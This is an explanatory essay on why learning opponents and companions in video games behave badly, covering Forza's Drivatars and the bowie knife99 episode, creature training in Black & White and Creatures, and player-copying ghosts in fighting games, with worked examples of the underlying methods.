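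Esaki promised "clean, tight and thrilling racing" and wrote that the studio had needed to reduce aggressive driving. He also said the cars would make natural, unscripted mistakes, such as braking too late and running wide. A car that brakes too late hits a player who is just ahead, so Turn 10 could have expected some collisions even from cars whose training included no ramming.

### Complaints after the change

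Three months after the release, Top Gear's *Forza Motorsport developer promises to improve the AI, car progression and penalties* (2024) reported that some players found the opponents erratic or too aggressive. Turn 10 said it had heard that the cars braked abruptly, braked too hard for mild corners, failed to accelerate out of corners and followed their racing lines too strictly. The studio made "overly aggressive AI" a top priority for early 2024, along with a cleaner run from the start to the first corner, where it said many of these faults were at their worst.

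Most of the faults on that list are closer to timidity than aggression. But if the car in front brakes for no reason, the player runs into the back of it and may well feel that the car did it on purpose. Players also called the older Drivatars, which learned from people, aggressive, so the complaint is poor evidence of whether a car learned its driving from people. The complaint is also partly a matter of taste, since Top Gear's writer enjoyed some rough racing and had not minded it when reviewing the game.

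By April 2025, Turn 10 had improved the cars' passing, reduced unnecessary braking and made them keep less strictly to their lines, but they still hit players. The studio now traced the collisions to traffic, where cars often left the ideal line for an improvised one and later had to rejoin it.

The physics of cornering suggests one reason why an improvised line is risky. The highest speed at which a car can take a bend is:

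v = √(μ × g × r)

Here μ is the grip of the tyres, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and r is the radius of the car's path. With μ at 1, a car on a wide line with a radius of 60 metres can take the bend at 87 km/h. If traffic forces it onto a tighter line with a radius of 45 metres, its limit drops to 76 km/h. If it still arrives at 87 km/h, it can't turn tightly enough, and after 30 metres of the bend it is about 2.4 metres outside its intended path. That is more than the width of most cars, so it hits any player alongside on the outside. Turn 10 said that it wanted its cars to be faster and to collide less when they were off the optimal line, but it did not say that they made this particular mistake.

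Turn 10 released its remedy, a "multi-line" system, in May 2025 as part of Update 20. The studio trained the cars on several lines of traffic, so that a car that could not use the best line could choose another optimised line and blend from one to another. Turn 10 also promised better race starts, collision avoidance and awareness of other cars. In the example above, a car with a prepared inside line would have a suitable speed for it and would brake earlier.

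Turn 10 knew the code and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in a game it was still selling, so its diagnosis deserves some trust. But the studio wrote the announcement before players had tried the update and gave no collision figures, so the announcement can't show whether the update fixed the problem.

### Why the comparison is weak

Besides dropping the player data, Turn 10 changed the cars' lines, their controls and the physics of their tyres.

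| | Forza Motorsport 7 (2017) | Forza Motorsport (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the driving style | Partly players' recorded driving | Simulated laps |
| Racing lines | 3, drawn by hand | 19, found by computer |
| Throttle and brake | Full or nothing | Gradual |
| Simulated tyre contact | 1 point, 60 times a second | 8 points, 360 times a second |
| Names and cars on the grid | Players' own | Players' own |

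The AI cars also became much faster. Wccftech's *Forza Motorsport Features Machine Learning Powered AI* (2023) reported that in Turn 10's demonstration at the Maple Valley track, the new system beat the old one by 13 seconds. This alone could produce more collisions, because a player can pull away from slower cars but has to race among cars of equal speed.

Suppose in both games a player takes one hit for every ten minutes spent close to other cars. In a 20-minute race against slow cars, the player might be clear of them after two minutes and take 0.2 hits on average. Against fast cars, the player might spend 15 minutes in traffic and take 1.5. If the new cars hit the player half as often per minute of traffic, the player would still take 0.75 hits, nearly four times as many as against the slow cars. Players would report that the ramming had got worse even though the rate of hits in traffic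 had fallen.

The number of complaints also depends on how many people play the game and whether they were promised clean racing that they didn't get. Without the number of collisions per hour in both games, nobody can tell whether ramming rose, fell or stayed the same after Forza stopped using player data.

The comparison rules out the claim that Drivatars ram only because people do. But the 2023 cars had a new controller, so its faults don't show whether code also caused the ramming in Forza Motorsport 5 or 7.

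Update 20 would make a better experiment than the 2023 release. The cars used no player data before or after the update, and players kept the same game and tyre physics. If Turn 10's records showed collisions fell sharply in May 2025, the change in how cars handle racing lines would be the likely cause, although the update's other improvements might explain part of the fall.

### The bowie knife99 episode

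The belief that Forza's cars copy bad drivers came back a year later, with a game from a different studio. Playground Games released Forza Horizon 6 on 19 May 2026, and buyers of the most expensive edition could play from 15 May. Three days after the release, the studio's *Thank You for Playing Forza Horizon 6!* (2026) acknowledged complaints that opponents were sometimes "too fast to compete with", especially at higher difficulty levels. The studio promised to look at its data but did not mention ramming.

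Clips of bowie knife99 spread over the following weekend. Sameteem's *Forza Horizon 6 Has Its Own Boogeyman, and Players are Terrified* (2026), a forum repost of an IGN article by Cade Onder, collects examples from 23 to 25 May and describes a car that often drove off the course to ram its next target. One clip shows no ramming, but a player who expected to win a drag race complains of losing to a tricycle. Insider Gaming attributed the car's bad reputation to both its aggression and how hard it was to beat.

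On Monday 25 May, the Xbox UK account wished a happy bank holiday to "everyone except bowie knife99". The same day, Crichton-Stuart, in *Forza Horizon 6 Drivatar Bowie Knife99 Is So Hated*, took the post as a joke at the expense of a particular player's AI double. She told readers that they were racing "a statistical model of their worst impulses", and that the real bowie knife99 might have no idea. The post was a single sentence and did not explain how the car worked.

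Other writers agreed that the car was based on a real person. Augustin, in *Forza Horizon 6's AI Drivatar bowie knife99 gains online infamy*, wrote that Drivatars imitate the owners of real accounts, and Smith, citing Kotaku, reported that this one belonged to a real player. Smith also reported a popular theory that it copied an influencer who had played before the release, which would explain why it was there from the first day. But the theory isn't needed to explain the car's presence by 19 May, because ordinary customers had been playing for up to four days by then. Insider Gaming disagreed that the car was based on a real person and described it as Playground's own creation.

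IGN tried to find the owner. An Xbox profile with the name existed but was private, and the account holder did not reply to IGN's request for comment. Nobody else came forward, apart from someone who set up an account called @BowieKnife99 on X to tease the people complaining. The Xbox profile's existence makes it less likely that Playground invented the name. It doesn't show that the game recorded the owner's driving, since the 2023 Forza Motorsport put real players' names on cars that weren't trained on their driving.

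### How an ordinary car could become notorious

Crichton-Stuart mentioned hundreds of separate complaints and clips about bowie knife99, but there could have been that many even if it drove no worse than other Drivatars. Windows Central's *Forza Horizon 6 community hits huge milestones* reported that people had played the game for 141 million hours in about ten days. If they spent a quarter of that time racing Drivatars, and each player took one hard hit an hour, there would have been about 35 million hits. If bowie knife99 appeared in one race in 50, as one of 11 equally rough opponents, it would account for one hit in 550, or about 64,000. If one victim in a hundred posted about it, there would be 640 posts.

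Some players suspected that the game was choosing bowie knife99 more often than other Drivatars. If bowie knife99 appeared in every second race, the same average driving would produce 1.6 million hits. Insider Gaming reported that the game fills the grid with friends' Drivatars first, and advised players to add friends if they wanted to see less of bowie knife99. If the game fills the remaining places from a small set of names, players with few friends will keep meeting the same ones.

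The joke also caused collisions, as players began to hunt the car and run it off the road. Insider Gaming and Windows Central both warned that it might hit back. Anyone who stays beside a car to ram it will be hit by it more often than someone who drives past, whether or not the car can retaliate.

Reports that the car left the course to hit players are harder to explain this way, because a car that only follows a racing line should stay on it. But Turn 10 had listed driving off the track among the faults of its 2023 cars in traffic, so the car may have left the course without chasing anyone. To tell the difference, someone would have to check whether bowie knife99 leaves the road more often when there is a player to hit.

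### What Playground changed

Playground released its next update on 15 June. Playground Games' *Forza Horizon 6 Series 2 Release Notes* (2026) mentions only better balancing of the Drivatars' difficulty. Forza Support's detailed list, *Forza Horizon 6 Series 2 Update (XBOX, Windows PC & Steam)*, adds a fix for "an issue with Drivatar race start behaviour" but does not describe it. In *Forza Horizon 6's latest patch may have quelled Bowie Knife99's rage*, Gould hoped that cars would be less likely to hit players side-on at the start line, but doubted that the patch would change how they drove after that. The update of 13 July then addressed collisions as cars entered corners, so the June update had not fixed everything.

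Playground made these changes to its opponents in general and did not mention bowie knife99 in the notes. If one badly behaved player had been the whole problem, the studio could have removed that player's Drivatar. The trouble at race starts and corners also resembles what Turn 10 had found in cars that did not copy any player. Both points are weak evidence that the game's own code was the cause. But a studio might also use general rules to restrain habits that its cars had copied, and Playground had little reason to remove a villain that many players enjoyed. Windows Central's writer asked the studio to leave the car as it was.

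Playground did not say in its post of 22 May, or in the notes for the two updates, whether the opponents in Forza Horizon 6 learn from individual players at all. Forza Support's long FAQ for the game mentions Drivatars only to explain that players can set the number of them, up to 11.

The indirect evidence doesn't settle the cause of bowie knife99's driving either. Turn 10 wrote in 2025 that its multi-line system would prepare the way for more authentic opponents "in our games", which suggests that later Forza games might use it. Game Industry Library states that Horizon 6 uses the 2023 method, with about 19 lines per circuit, but gives no source. That method could hardly be the whole system in Horizon 6, because players can build their own routes anywhere on the map and nobody could have prepared lines for those in advance.

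### The name on the car

The articles that describe bowie knife99 as copying a real player closely match what Xbox told players about Forza Horizon 2 in 2014. By 2026 that description was 12 years old, and Turn 10 had publicly stopped using the method in its own series.

The names are one reason players still believe that the cars learned bad driving from real people. A player hit by a car called "Opponent 7" will probably blame the game. If the car has a real person's name, the player can blame that person, and this explanation seems obvious when the name is a friend's and the friend painted the car. In the 2023 Forza Motorsport it was always wrong, but players couldn't have learned that from anything on the screen.

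### Tests that would settle the cause

Players could test whether bowie knife99 really is rougher than other Drivatars. After completing a race in Horizon 6, they can rerun it with their own settings, including the number of Drivatars, the weather, the number of laps and the cars allowed. They could put every driver in the same model of car, record many races and count the hits from each driver. Someone should hide the names in the recordings before anyone else counts the hits, so that expectations don't bias the count.

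The number of races players would need to detect a difference depends on its size. Suppose an ordinary Drivatar hits the player in 5% of races and bowie knife99 does so in 10%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), players would need about 435 appearances of each. With five-minute races, that is about 36 hours of racing if both cars are always on the grid. If bowie knife99 hit the player in 20% of races, they would need about 75 appearances of each.

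If bowie knife99 hit players only as often as other cars did, its fame would come from how often people met it and how eagerly they posted about it. If it hit them more often, its driving would be different, but the cause could be either a copied player or a designer who had given it a high aggression setting. Playground could separate the effect of the name from that of the driving by giving the same driver settings to cars with different names. If the hit rate depended on the settings and not the name, the next step would be to find out where the settings came from.

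To find out whether Drivatars copy their owners, someone would have to compare them with telemetry, the detailed record of how those owners drive. Forza's developers can collect such records. In 2024 Turn 10 arranged to take telemetry directly from experienced players to correct the game's collision penalties. Each Drivatar would have to resemble its owner more than it resembles strangers, because all competent drivers brake before corners and most brake in similar places. Researchers could match each of 100 Drivatars with the most similar of the 100 owners. They would find the right owner about once by luck, so 40 correct matches would show that the game is copying people.

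An experiment that changed how people drive would be more convincing still, and a group of friends could run it without Playground's help. They would measure how often their Drivatars hit people, then draw lots to decide who would ram rivals for a month and who would drive cleanly. Suppose that the rammers' Drivatars went from hitting players in 6% of races to 15%, while the clean drivers' went from 6% to 8%. The effect of the ramming would be the difference between the two changes:

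(15 − 6) − (8 − 6) = 7 percentage points

The clean drivers' increase of two points would cover anything that affected both groups, such as a patch in the middle of the month.

If the two groups' Drivatars changed equally, either the game might not learn from players at all, or it might filter conduct such as ramming out of the training data. The friends could check by having everyone in the ramming group also pick up a harmless habit, such as braking early for every corner. If their Drivatars began to brake early but did not ram, the game would be learning from its players but leaving out the ramming.

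## Creatures taught to be cruel

Training the creature is a large part of Black & White, so nobody needs an experiment to find out whether it learned from its player. When a player has taught it to eat villagers, the player chose the bad behaviour. The player's choice is a third explanation for a badly behaved character, alongside copied driving and faulty code. It explains deliberate cruelty well, but it is less useful for the lessons that several players said they taught by accident.

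### How the creature chose what to do

*Artificial Intelligence in Games* (Wexler, 2002), written by a student at the University of Rochester, uses notes by Richard Evans, the game's chief AI developer, to explain how the creature worked. Evans wanted a lovable animal that would also learn how to satisfy its master.

Before it acted, the creature needed a desire, such as hunger or anger. Evans represented desires with perceptrons, which are very simple neural networks. A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. With two inputs, the desire to eat might be:

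desire to eat = w₁ × hunger + w₂ × tiredness

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each input counted, and learning changed them. A lookup table then matched the desire with an action, so a hungry creature would look for something to eat. The creature picked its food using a decision tree, a series of questions about an object that ends in a yes or a no. The player's strokes and slaps shaped these trees.

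The creature also learned without strokes or slaps. If it bit a fence, it learned that fences taste horrible and barely relieve hunger, and avoided them afterwards. If the player kept ordering it to attack one kind of villager, it might begin to do so unprompted. It could imitate villagers, other creatures and the player, and it kept a record of the player's personality to work out what would please them. A player who threw villagers about could therefore teach the creature to do the same without ever stroking it as a reward.

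### Building a tree from strokes and slaps

Wexler reproduces an example from Evans in which a creature attacks nine towns and the player responds to each attack. Here are six of the nine. A positive number means that the player approved.

| Town | Defence | Tribe | Player's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Weak | Celtic | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Weak | Celtic | +0.4 |
| Friendly | Strong | Norse | −1.0 |
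| Enemy | Strong | Norse | −0.2 |
| Friendly | Medium | Greek | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Medium | Greek | +0.2 |

The game had to find the questions that best separate the attacks the player liked from those the player disliked. Evans based the method on ID3, an algorithm by Ross Quinlan, and wrote that "the best decision tree is the one that minimizes entropy". Entropy measures how mixed a group is. If p is the share of attacks in the group that the player approved of and q is the share the player did not, the entropy is:

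H = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

It is 0 when the player judged every attack in the group the same way, and 1 when the group is split evenly. (Evans's method compared the feedback values themselves. Counting only approval and disapproval keeps the sums short.)

The player approved of two of the six attacks, which gives an entropy of 0.92. Splitting the attacks by whether the town was friendly puts three attacks in each group. The player disapproved of all three attacks on friendly towns, for an entropy of 0, and approved of two of the three on enemy towns, for an entropy of 0.92. The average is 0.46. Splitting by defence gives an average of 0.67, because approval is evenly divided in the weak and medium groups and only the strong group has the same response throughout. Splitting by tribe also gives 0.67. The tree therefore splits first on whether the town is friendly, and the creature leaves friendly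 towns alone.

For enemy towns the tree needs a second question, and asking about either strength or tribe would fit the six attacks equally well. The player disliked one of the three attacks on enemy towns, and its target was both the only strong town and the only Norse town of the three. A player who meant "stay away from strong towns" might end up with a creature that spares the Norse and attacks strong towns of every other tribe.

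In Evans's example, the creature also attacked a strong Greek town, and the player's feedback was −0.4. The player had approved of attacking a Greek town with medium defences, so the tribe no longer explains the feedback, but the defence still does. From all nine attacks, the creature correctly learns to pick on the weak. Following the resulting tree, it spares friendly towns, attacks weak enemies and avoids strong ones. Among enemies with medium defences, it attacks Greeks but not Aztecs.

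Creatures learn what to eat in the same way. PC Gamer's *Black & White let us be flawed gods in a world* describes its writer slapping an ape for eating the character who gave the creature tutorials, patting it for eating a pig, and slapping it again for eating a villager. Of the three meals, only the pig was not human. By the writer's account, the creature later became trustworthy enough to tend crops and put out fires, though it still relieved itself in the grain store.

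A crueller player could have reversed this lesson with a few strokes. If the "human" branch of the tree stores the average feedback, two slaps worth −1 each give an average of −1. Stroking the creature for eating the next two villagers, at +1 each, brings the average to 0, and a third stroke brings it to +0.2. Villagers now count as approved food, so the creature is more likely to choose one the next time it is hungry. The real game may have weighted old and new lessons differently, but nothing in a method that follows feedback prevents the creature from learning this.

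### Cruelty that the game rewarded

Lionhead expected some players to be wicked and designed the game to reflect their behaviour. Peter Molyneux, who led the design, told Computer Graphics World before the release that the world "changes to reflect what you are like". If a player mostly made evil choices, the land would grow darker and the creature would start to look demonic. GamesRadar+'s *Playing God* (2026) traces this taste for wickedness to the games of Molyneux's previous studio, Bullfrog, including Dungeon Keeper, which more or less encouraged players to build torture chambers.

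Cruelty also helped players gain power. Steven Poole's book *Trigger Happy*, in a copy hosted by ManualsOnline, describes how a god who drowned some worshippers or burned them with fireballs frightened the rest into more fervent worship. Worship gave the god power to cast spells and control more villagers. A player who taught the creature to terrorise a village may have done so for enjoyment, or just because they had noticed that terror increased worship.

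It would be odd to call such a creature faulty. But the cruelty may not have been entirely the player's choice, because Lionhead decided how the game rewarded fear. Poole reports, without giving figures, that most players tried being wicked for a while and then went back to being good, partly because the designers had made evil too dull and partly because the villagers were so endearing. If he is right, the rewards were not enough to keep most players cruel, and those who stayed cruel probably wanted to.

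There is little evidence of what players taught their creatures. In the reader comments on Slashdot's *Talking 'Bout Game AIs*, one player answered a sceptic by asking when he had last taught his Tamagotchi "to terrorize a village". Another reassured somebody whose creature was throwing villagers around that this made the creature evil, not its owner. That is fair only if the owner had not taught the habit by stroking the creature for throwing people or by throwing them first.

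### Tickling and slapping Norns

Players left a fuller record of deliberate cruelty in Creatures, a 1996 game about raising small furry animals called Norns. The player tickles a Norn to reward it and slaps it to punish it, as in Black & White, but Norns learn quite differently.

*Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996) describes a Norn with about 1,000 simulated neurons and roughly 5,000 connections between them. Sixteen of the neurons stand for possible actions, such as walking west or activating an object, and the Norn performs the action whose neuron is most active. It also has drives, such as hunger and the wish to avoid pain. Anything that raises a drive produces a punishment chemical, and anything that lowers a drive the Norn currently has produces a reward chemical. Eating therefore rewards a Norn only if it is hungry, whether or not its owner is in the room.

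Owners react late, so the designers let each connection remain open to reward or punishment for a while after use. This openness fades exponentially. If it halves every two seconds (the paper gives no figure), and t is the number of seconds since the Norn used the connection, the share left is:

openness = (½)^(t/2)

A Norn might hit another Norn and then push a toy four seconds later. If the owner slaps it as it pushes the toy, the slap counts four times as heavily against pushing the toy as against hitting, because the connection behind the push is fully open to change and the one behind the hit is only a quarter as open.

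Toby Simpson and Mark Ashton, two of the developers of the 1998 sequel Creatures 2, advised players to use both tickles and slaps sparingly, in tips that Cheatbook reproduces. Each one marks whatever the Norn was doing as wise or unwise, and a Norn that gets them all the time ends up confused.

A single misplaced slap need not do lasting damage. Every connection in a Norn's brain has a short-term weight, which reacts strongly to a single event, and a long-term weight, which behaves like a moving average of many events. After a slap, the two weights drift back towards each other, the long-term one more slowly. The Norn should therefore strongly avoid the punished action at first, then less so, unless the player keeps slapping it.

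### When slapping also taught fear

According to Creatures Wiki, a slap tells a Norn that its last action on an object was bad, so it will probably not repeat that action on objects of the same type. *Even in a Very Simple Life Form Behavioral Analysis is too Simple*, a blog post about Creatures 3, reports that slapping stops most unwanted behaviour but also makes the creature more inclined to run from whatever it is looking at. The post attributes this to fear, since frightened creatures flee.

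Simpson said much the same when the first game came out. He told Moreton (1996), in *I bred a monster on my computer*, that Norns whose owners smack them too much "get paranoid, stop learning, become frightened, run away from the hand", and sometimes start smacking each other. Moreton had often slapped a disobedient Norn called Mikey. When a female tried to kiss Mikey, he fled squealing and eventually thumped her. The article can't show that the slaps caused this, because there was no identical Norn raised without slapping to compare him with.

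The creature in Black & White seems to have had a similar weakness. *Black&White creature training*, a player's guide, warns that a creature that is more frightened than curious will not learn well, and that one punished without being comforted afterwards will treat the punishment as abuse. A player who tries to beat cruelty out of a creature may therefore make it harder to teach. The guide recommends building up the creature's curiosity to outweigh its fear. It also offers what it calls the nasty solution, punishing the fear.

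A creature learns to flee from an owner who slaps it, but some other bad behaviour is innate. According to the blog post, Grendels, the villains of the series, have a genetic instinct to hit Norns, and hitting any creature lowers their anger, which makes it rewarding. A player can train a Grendel to stop, but the instinct resurfaces and the player has to repeat the training. Someone who saw only the hitting might blame the owner for an instinct that the designers put in the genes.

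In Creatures 2, many Norns began walking into walls and forgot how to eat and sleep after about an hour of play. Players named this One Hour Stupidity Syndrome. According to Creatures Wiki, Lis Morris traced it to reward and punishment chemicals building up in the brain, so that the Norn was rewarded all the time, whether or not it did anything right. Even a Norn whose owner had taught it perfectly could therefore seem neglected. Several players released corrected genomes.

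### Players who tortured their Norns

Steve Grand, who conceived Creatures, foresaw that some players would abuse the creatures. In early notes quoted on Creatures Wiki, he imagined a game that would suit a naturalist, a father, a granny and somebody who wanted to butcher the animals mercilessly.

That last customer called himself AntiNorn and ran a website called Tortured Norns, where he posted pictures of abused Norns and copies of them for other players to download. Mark Frauenfelder interviewed him for Wired.com in 1998 and later reprinted the article as *The Norn Torturer*. It describes Norns that AntiNorn starved, handed over to Grendels and beat from the moment they hatched. He said that he enjoyed this, though he also liked breeding, teaching and even rehabilitating Norns, and that he had started the site to see how other players would react. Some sent him death threats. One player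 collected about 60 signatures on a petition to have the site removed from a ring of linked Creatures websites, because she thought it emotionally abused the children who found it.

AntiNorn was cruel to the Norns, but neither account describes the Norns themselves as cruel to anyone. They were frightened, ill or drunk. The episode is therefore weaker evidence that players teach characters to behave badly than its notoriety suggests. It does show that some people will misuse a learning character on purpose, and that a designer can foresee this.

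The damage can also reach people who had no part in the teaching. In Black & White, the player who teaches the creature usually lives with the result, and if it eats that player's worshippers, nobody else loses any. A Drivatar that rams other cars is a nuisance to strangers. Norns fall in between, because a player could save one as a file and email it to somebody else. Mike Sharples, a professor of educational technology, foresaw trouble from this in *Nine hours to live in Eden* (Sharples, 1998), a review of Creatures 2. He called the series an experiment in the ethics of artificial life, and noted that players were already altering the Norns' genetic code and that the new game would let advanced users cross Norns with Grendels to make a vicious Norn.

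The first Norn that AntiNorn offered for download was called Slave. According to Creatures Wiki, she had learned to call the player's hand "God", arrived with a toxin in her blood and had a genetic problem with alcohol. AntiNorn boasted that Norn lovers everywhere had imported her and "unwittingly mated to create abnormally drunk children", though he had every reason to exaggerate how many did so. Her word for the hand was learned and her illness was treatable, but her descendants could inherit the alcohol problem. *The Norn Torturer* reports that several players nursed tortured Norns back to health and offered them on their own sites.

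Some critics worried more about the players than about the Norns. John Andrews, the head of a British teachers' association, asked in Moreton's article whether corporal punishment was the way to teach children right from wrong. In a later debate among players, a minority feared that hurting Norns might harden people towards real animals. Creatures Wiki supports this concern with general research on violent games, but cites no studies of people who played Creatures.

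### Lessons nobody meant to give

Some creatures learned things their players had not meant to teach, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that bad conduct was the player's choice. One commenter on Slashdot saw his creature growling with hunger, so he fed it and rewarded it. The game then displayed the message "your creature will eat more when it's tired". He complained that players could not know what they were rewarding.

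The perceptron for eating shows how this can happen. A common textbook rule changes each weight in proportion to its input:

new weight = old weight + α × feedback × input

Suppose the creature has a hunger of 0.9 and a tiredness of 0.5, with weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. A stroke of +1 raises the hunger weight to 0.78, as the player intended. It also raises the tiredness weight from 0.1 to 0.2, because the creature happened to be tired. Later, when the creature is exhausted (1.0) and hardly hungry (0.1), its desire to eat is 0.28, up from the 0.16 it would have been before the stroke.

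One well-chosen slap could undo most of the mistake. If the player slaps the creature for eating in that exhausted state, the tiredness weight falls from 0.2 to 0 and the hunger weight only from 0.78 to 0.76. But the player has to know that tiredness is the problem, because slapping the creature for eating when it is both hungry and tired would also weaken what it has correctly learned about eating when hungry.

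Another Slashdot commenter had a cow that kept pulling up bushes. It threw one at a villager, one at some food and one at a tree, then ate one, and the player slapped it each time. The player wanted the cow to leave bushes alone, but the slaps came after the throwing, so the cow may have learned only that it had chosen the wrong target. The post reads like a joke, though, and the player may have been exaggerating.

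A player in the forum thread *Self-Sufficient and Occupied Creature?* described a chain of such errors, each a slap meant as a correction. Slapping the creature when it wanted to play made it afraid of its owner. The player later slapped it when it had just sat down, and after that it would not sleep for a long time. Then the player slapped it for waking up. The person who started the thread, whose own creature sat staring in one direction for hours, wondered whether to replace its mind with another one.

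In all these cases the player caused the behaviour, because it would not have changed without the stroke or the slap, but did not necessarily choose it. The player chose to reward the creature, but Evans's method determined whether the reward counted towards hunger, tiredness or both. A player who strokes a creature after nine of the ten times it eats villagers is unlikely to have encouraged the habit by accident, but one who strokes it once, just after it has put out a fire and eaten a bystander, probably meant to reward it for putting out the fire.

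How much blame players deserve for accidentally teaching a creature bad behaviour also depends on whether they could notice the lesson and undo it. Black & White announced some lessons, so a player who read that the creature would now eat when tired, and did nothing, had some say in what followed. For many mistakes, the game gave no such warning. A user review on GameSpot complained that faults in the creature's development often became noticeable only hours after they had occurred. Loading an earlier save did not help, because the game always kept the latest version of the creature.

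*Creatures 2* reduced the guesswork in disciplining a Norn, but only for owners who had first taught it to talk. According to Simpson's manual for the game, a Norn that has learned enough words can answer "what" and "why", so its owner can find out what it is doing and why before deciding whether to slap it. The owner can also type "yes" or "no" instead of tickling or slapping it.

Malkin (2013), in *Creatures Online*, reported that the studio Fishing Cactus was experimenting with a more direct remedy for a planned sequel. A thought bubble showed what the Norn had just done and which drive had prompted it, with "yes" and "no" buttons underneath. Some fans disliked the idea and wanted to keep scratching heads and smacking bottoms. But with the bubble, the owner of the hungry creature would have seen "eating" and "tired" together before rewarding it, and could have pressed "no".

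## Fighting-game opponents that repeat a player's exploits

A ghost in a fighting game is meant to fight like one particular player. Rivals practise against it, and its owner can fight it to find their own weaknesses. This suggests a fourth view of bad conduct, in which a ghost that wins with its owner's cheap tricks is working as intended, because a copy without them would be worse practice. Someone who challenges a friend's ghost wants to fight that friend, while someone who starts a Forza race usually just wants to race, so this view fits Forza's Drivatars less well, although Siliconera once likened them to Tekken's ghosts.

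The argument holds only if the ghost copies its owner. The best-documented ghosts are the Shadows that Microsoft added to the Xbox One game Killer Instinct in a free update in 2015.

### How a Shadow records a match

Derek Neal and Bruce Hayles of the studio Iron Galaxy, two of the main developers of Shadows, presented the system in a conference talk, *Designing AI for Competitive Games* (2016). According to a player's guide on the official forum, *Looking for "Shadow Lab" friends*, a new Shadow learns from three matches against a computer-controlled fighter named Jago, who mostly throws fireballs in one match, attacks at close range in another and jumps a lot in the third. After later matches, the owner can add the recording to the Shadow by pressing "Save Shadow Data".

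According to JikGuard's *The Killer Groove* (2017), a repost of an article by Tommy Thompson, the game records every movement, jump, block and combo (a chain of hits), along with both fighters' health, the distance between them and the time left. A program then groups these actions into patterns, such as keeping an opponent away with fireballs, and links each pattern to the situation in which it occurred. One match yields 400 to 700 patterns. A Shadow keeps up to 40 matches for each character it might face, so it can hold up to 28,000 patterns for one opponent.

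To choose a move, the game uses case-based reasoning, which means finding a stored situation like the present one and repeating what the player did then. Griebsch (2022), in *Player Imitation*, describes a version he built himself, based on the same concept. It compares the current situation with each stored one and adds up the differences:

dissimilarity = Σ (weight × difference)

Griebsch gives position a weight of 5 and health a weight of 1. Suppose the fighter now has full health. In one stored case it had 10% health and stood in nearly the same place, so the differences are 0.9 for health and 0.1 for position, and the weighted total is 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4. In another case the health matches exactly but the position differs by 0.4, for a total of 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. The program repeats the action from the first case because its total is lower. If a player uses an exploit only when nearly beaten,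 the ghost could therefore use it at full health.

Hayles told GamesRadar in *Thought Shao Kahn was tough?* that "everything your shadow does in a fight is something you've actually done before". Neal's *Shadow Training Manual, V1.0* describes exceptions. A Shadow with fewer than three matches against a character uses data from its matches against another character. A new Shadow guesses how to interrupt combos it has never seen, with a fixed success rate of 33%.

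### A ghost with one unblockable trick

Suppose a player has a trick that nobody can block and uses it in 40% of openings, the moments when both fighters are free to attack. An opponent can avoid it only by jumping in advance. In the other 60% of openings the player uses an ordinary attack, which an opponent on the ground blocks but a jumping opponent does not. The results, in points of health, are:

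| | Opponent stays on the ground | Opponent jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost uses the trick | Opponent loses 30 | Ghost loses 25 |
| Ghost uses an ordinary attack | Nobody loses health | Opponent loses 10 |

A ghost that picks at random from its records also uses the trick 40% of the time. An opponent who stays on the ground loses an average of 0.4 × 30 = 12 points per opening and has a 92% chance of meeting the trick at least once in five openings. After a few matches, the opponent learns to jump every time. The ghost then loses an average of 0.4 × 25 = 10 points per opening and the opponent loses 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the opponent gains an average lead of 4 points per opening.

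A human player would notice the jumping and use the trick less. The player does best at the rate p that makes staying on the ground and jumping equally bad for the opponent:

30p = 10(1 − p) − 25p

This gives p ≈ 0.15, and the opponent loses about 4.6 points per opening either way. A ghost stuck at 40% keeps losing to the same jump. But if nothing avoided the trick, learning wouldn't help, and the opponent would lose 12 points per opening until the studio changed the game.

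Killer Instinct's rule against repetition would restrain a trick that a Shadow's owner used once, but would hardly affect one the owner used habitually. Neal writes that Shadows try not to repeat the same action, but that each new recording of it counts as an additional action. If 40 of 100 stored openings contain the trick and the game sets aside the one it has just used, 39 of the remaining 99 still contain it.

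Neal also writes that a Shadow can change its tactics as its owner would, provided the saved matches show the owner doing so. In the forum thread *Shadows AI retrospective discussion*, a player who much preferred Shadows to other computer opponents still wrote that Shadows couldn't adapt and were easier to beat than the people they copied. Both accounts can be right if few owners saved matches in which they dropped a favourite tactic after it stopped working.

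### Tekken's ghosts and Street Fighter's rivals

Tekken 6 and 7 already had ghosts, according to Esports.gg's *Tekken 8 Super Ghost Battle*, but they may not have copied their players closely. Kohei Ikeda, the director of Tekken 8, told Ellison in *The minds behind Tekken 8 reveal how they made a masterpiece* that the team's previous AI did not move as they had imagined even after hundreds or a thousand games. An early Tekken ghost that repeated one attack is therefore weak evidence of how its owner played.

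Tekken 8 (2024) updates its ghosts while the player fights. Automaton's *Tekken’s Katsuhiro Harada wants future fighting games, including Tekken, to be freed* says they use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term reward of each action. The article draws on a Japanese report of a talk by the series' producer. With Q-learning, a ghost would copy the player only if it were rewarded for matching the player's moves. If it were rewarded for winning, it might discover its own tactics. Automaton doesn't say which reward Bandai Namco used.

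Street Fighter 6 took a different approach in 2024 with its V-Rivals. According to Kotaku, the player chooses a rank, character and control type, and the game generates an opponent from data on ranked players. One person's exploit would almost disappear in such a mixture, but a trick that was popular at a certain rank would still appear. If only one player in 100 used a trick, and did so in 40% of openings, an opponent that sampled from all 100 equally would use it in 0.4%.

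Capcom later added special V-Rivals based on individual players, which are closer to Tekken's ghosts. Gundroog's *Woshige Appears As A Special V-Rival In Street Fighter 6* describes one modelled on the professional player Ryuichi "Woshige" Shigeno, and Quintanilla's *Haitani Joins Street Fighter 6 Battle Hub as Special V-Rival* reports another based on a Japanese tournament veteran.

### What ghosts have copied

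Taunts are the clearest documented examples of copied bad manners. The week after Shadows were released, Kotaku reported on a video in which a player's Shadow celebrated a win by teabagging (crouching repeatedly over a beaten opponent), as the player had done.

In Tekken 8, a player called Fergus_TK deliberately taught a ghost to taunt. According to Buzzaria, the ghost learned to teabag whenever it dropped a combo (failed to finish a chain of hits). This is good evidence that the ghost copied the behaviour, because a designer would have little reason to make a fighter taunt after its own mistake.

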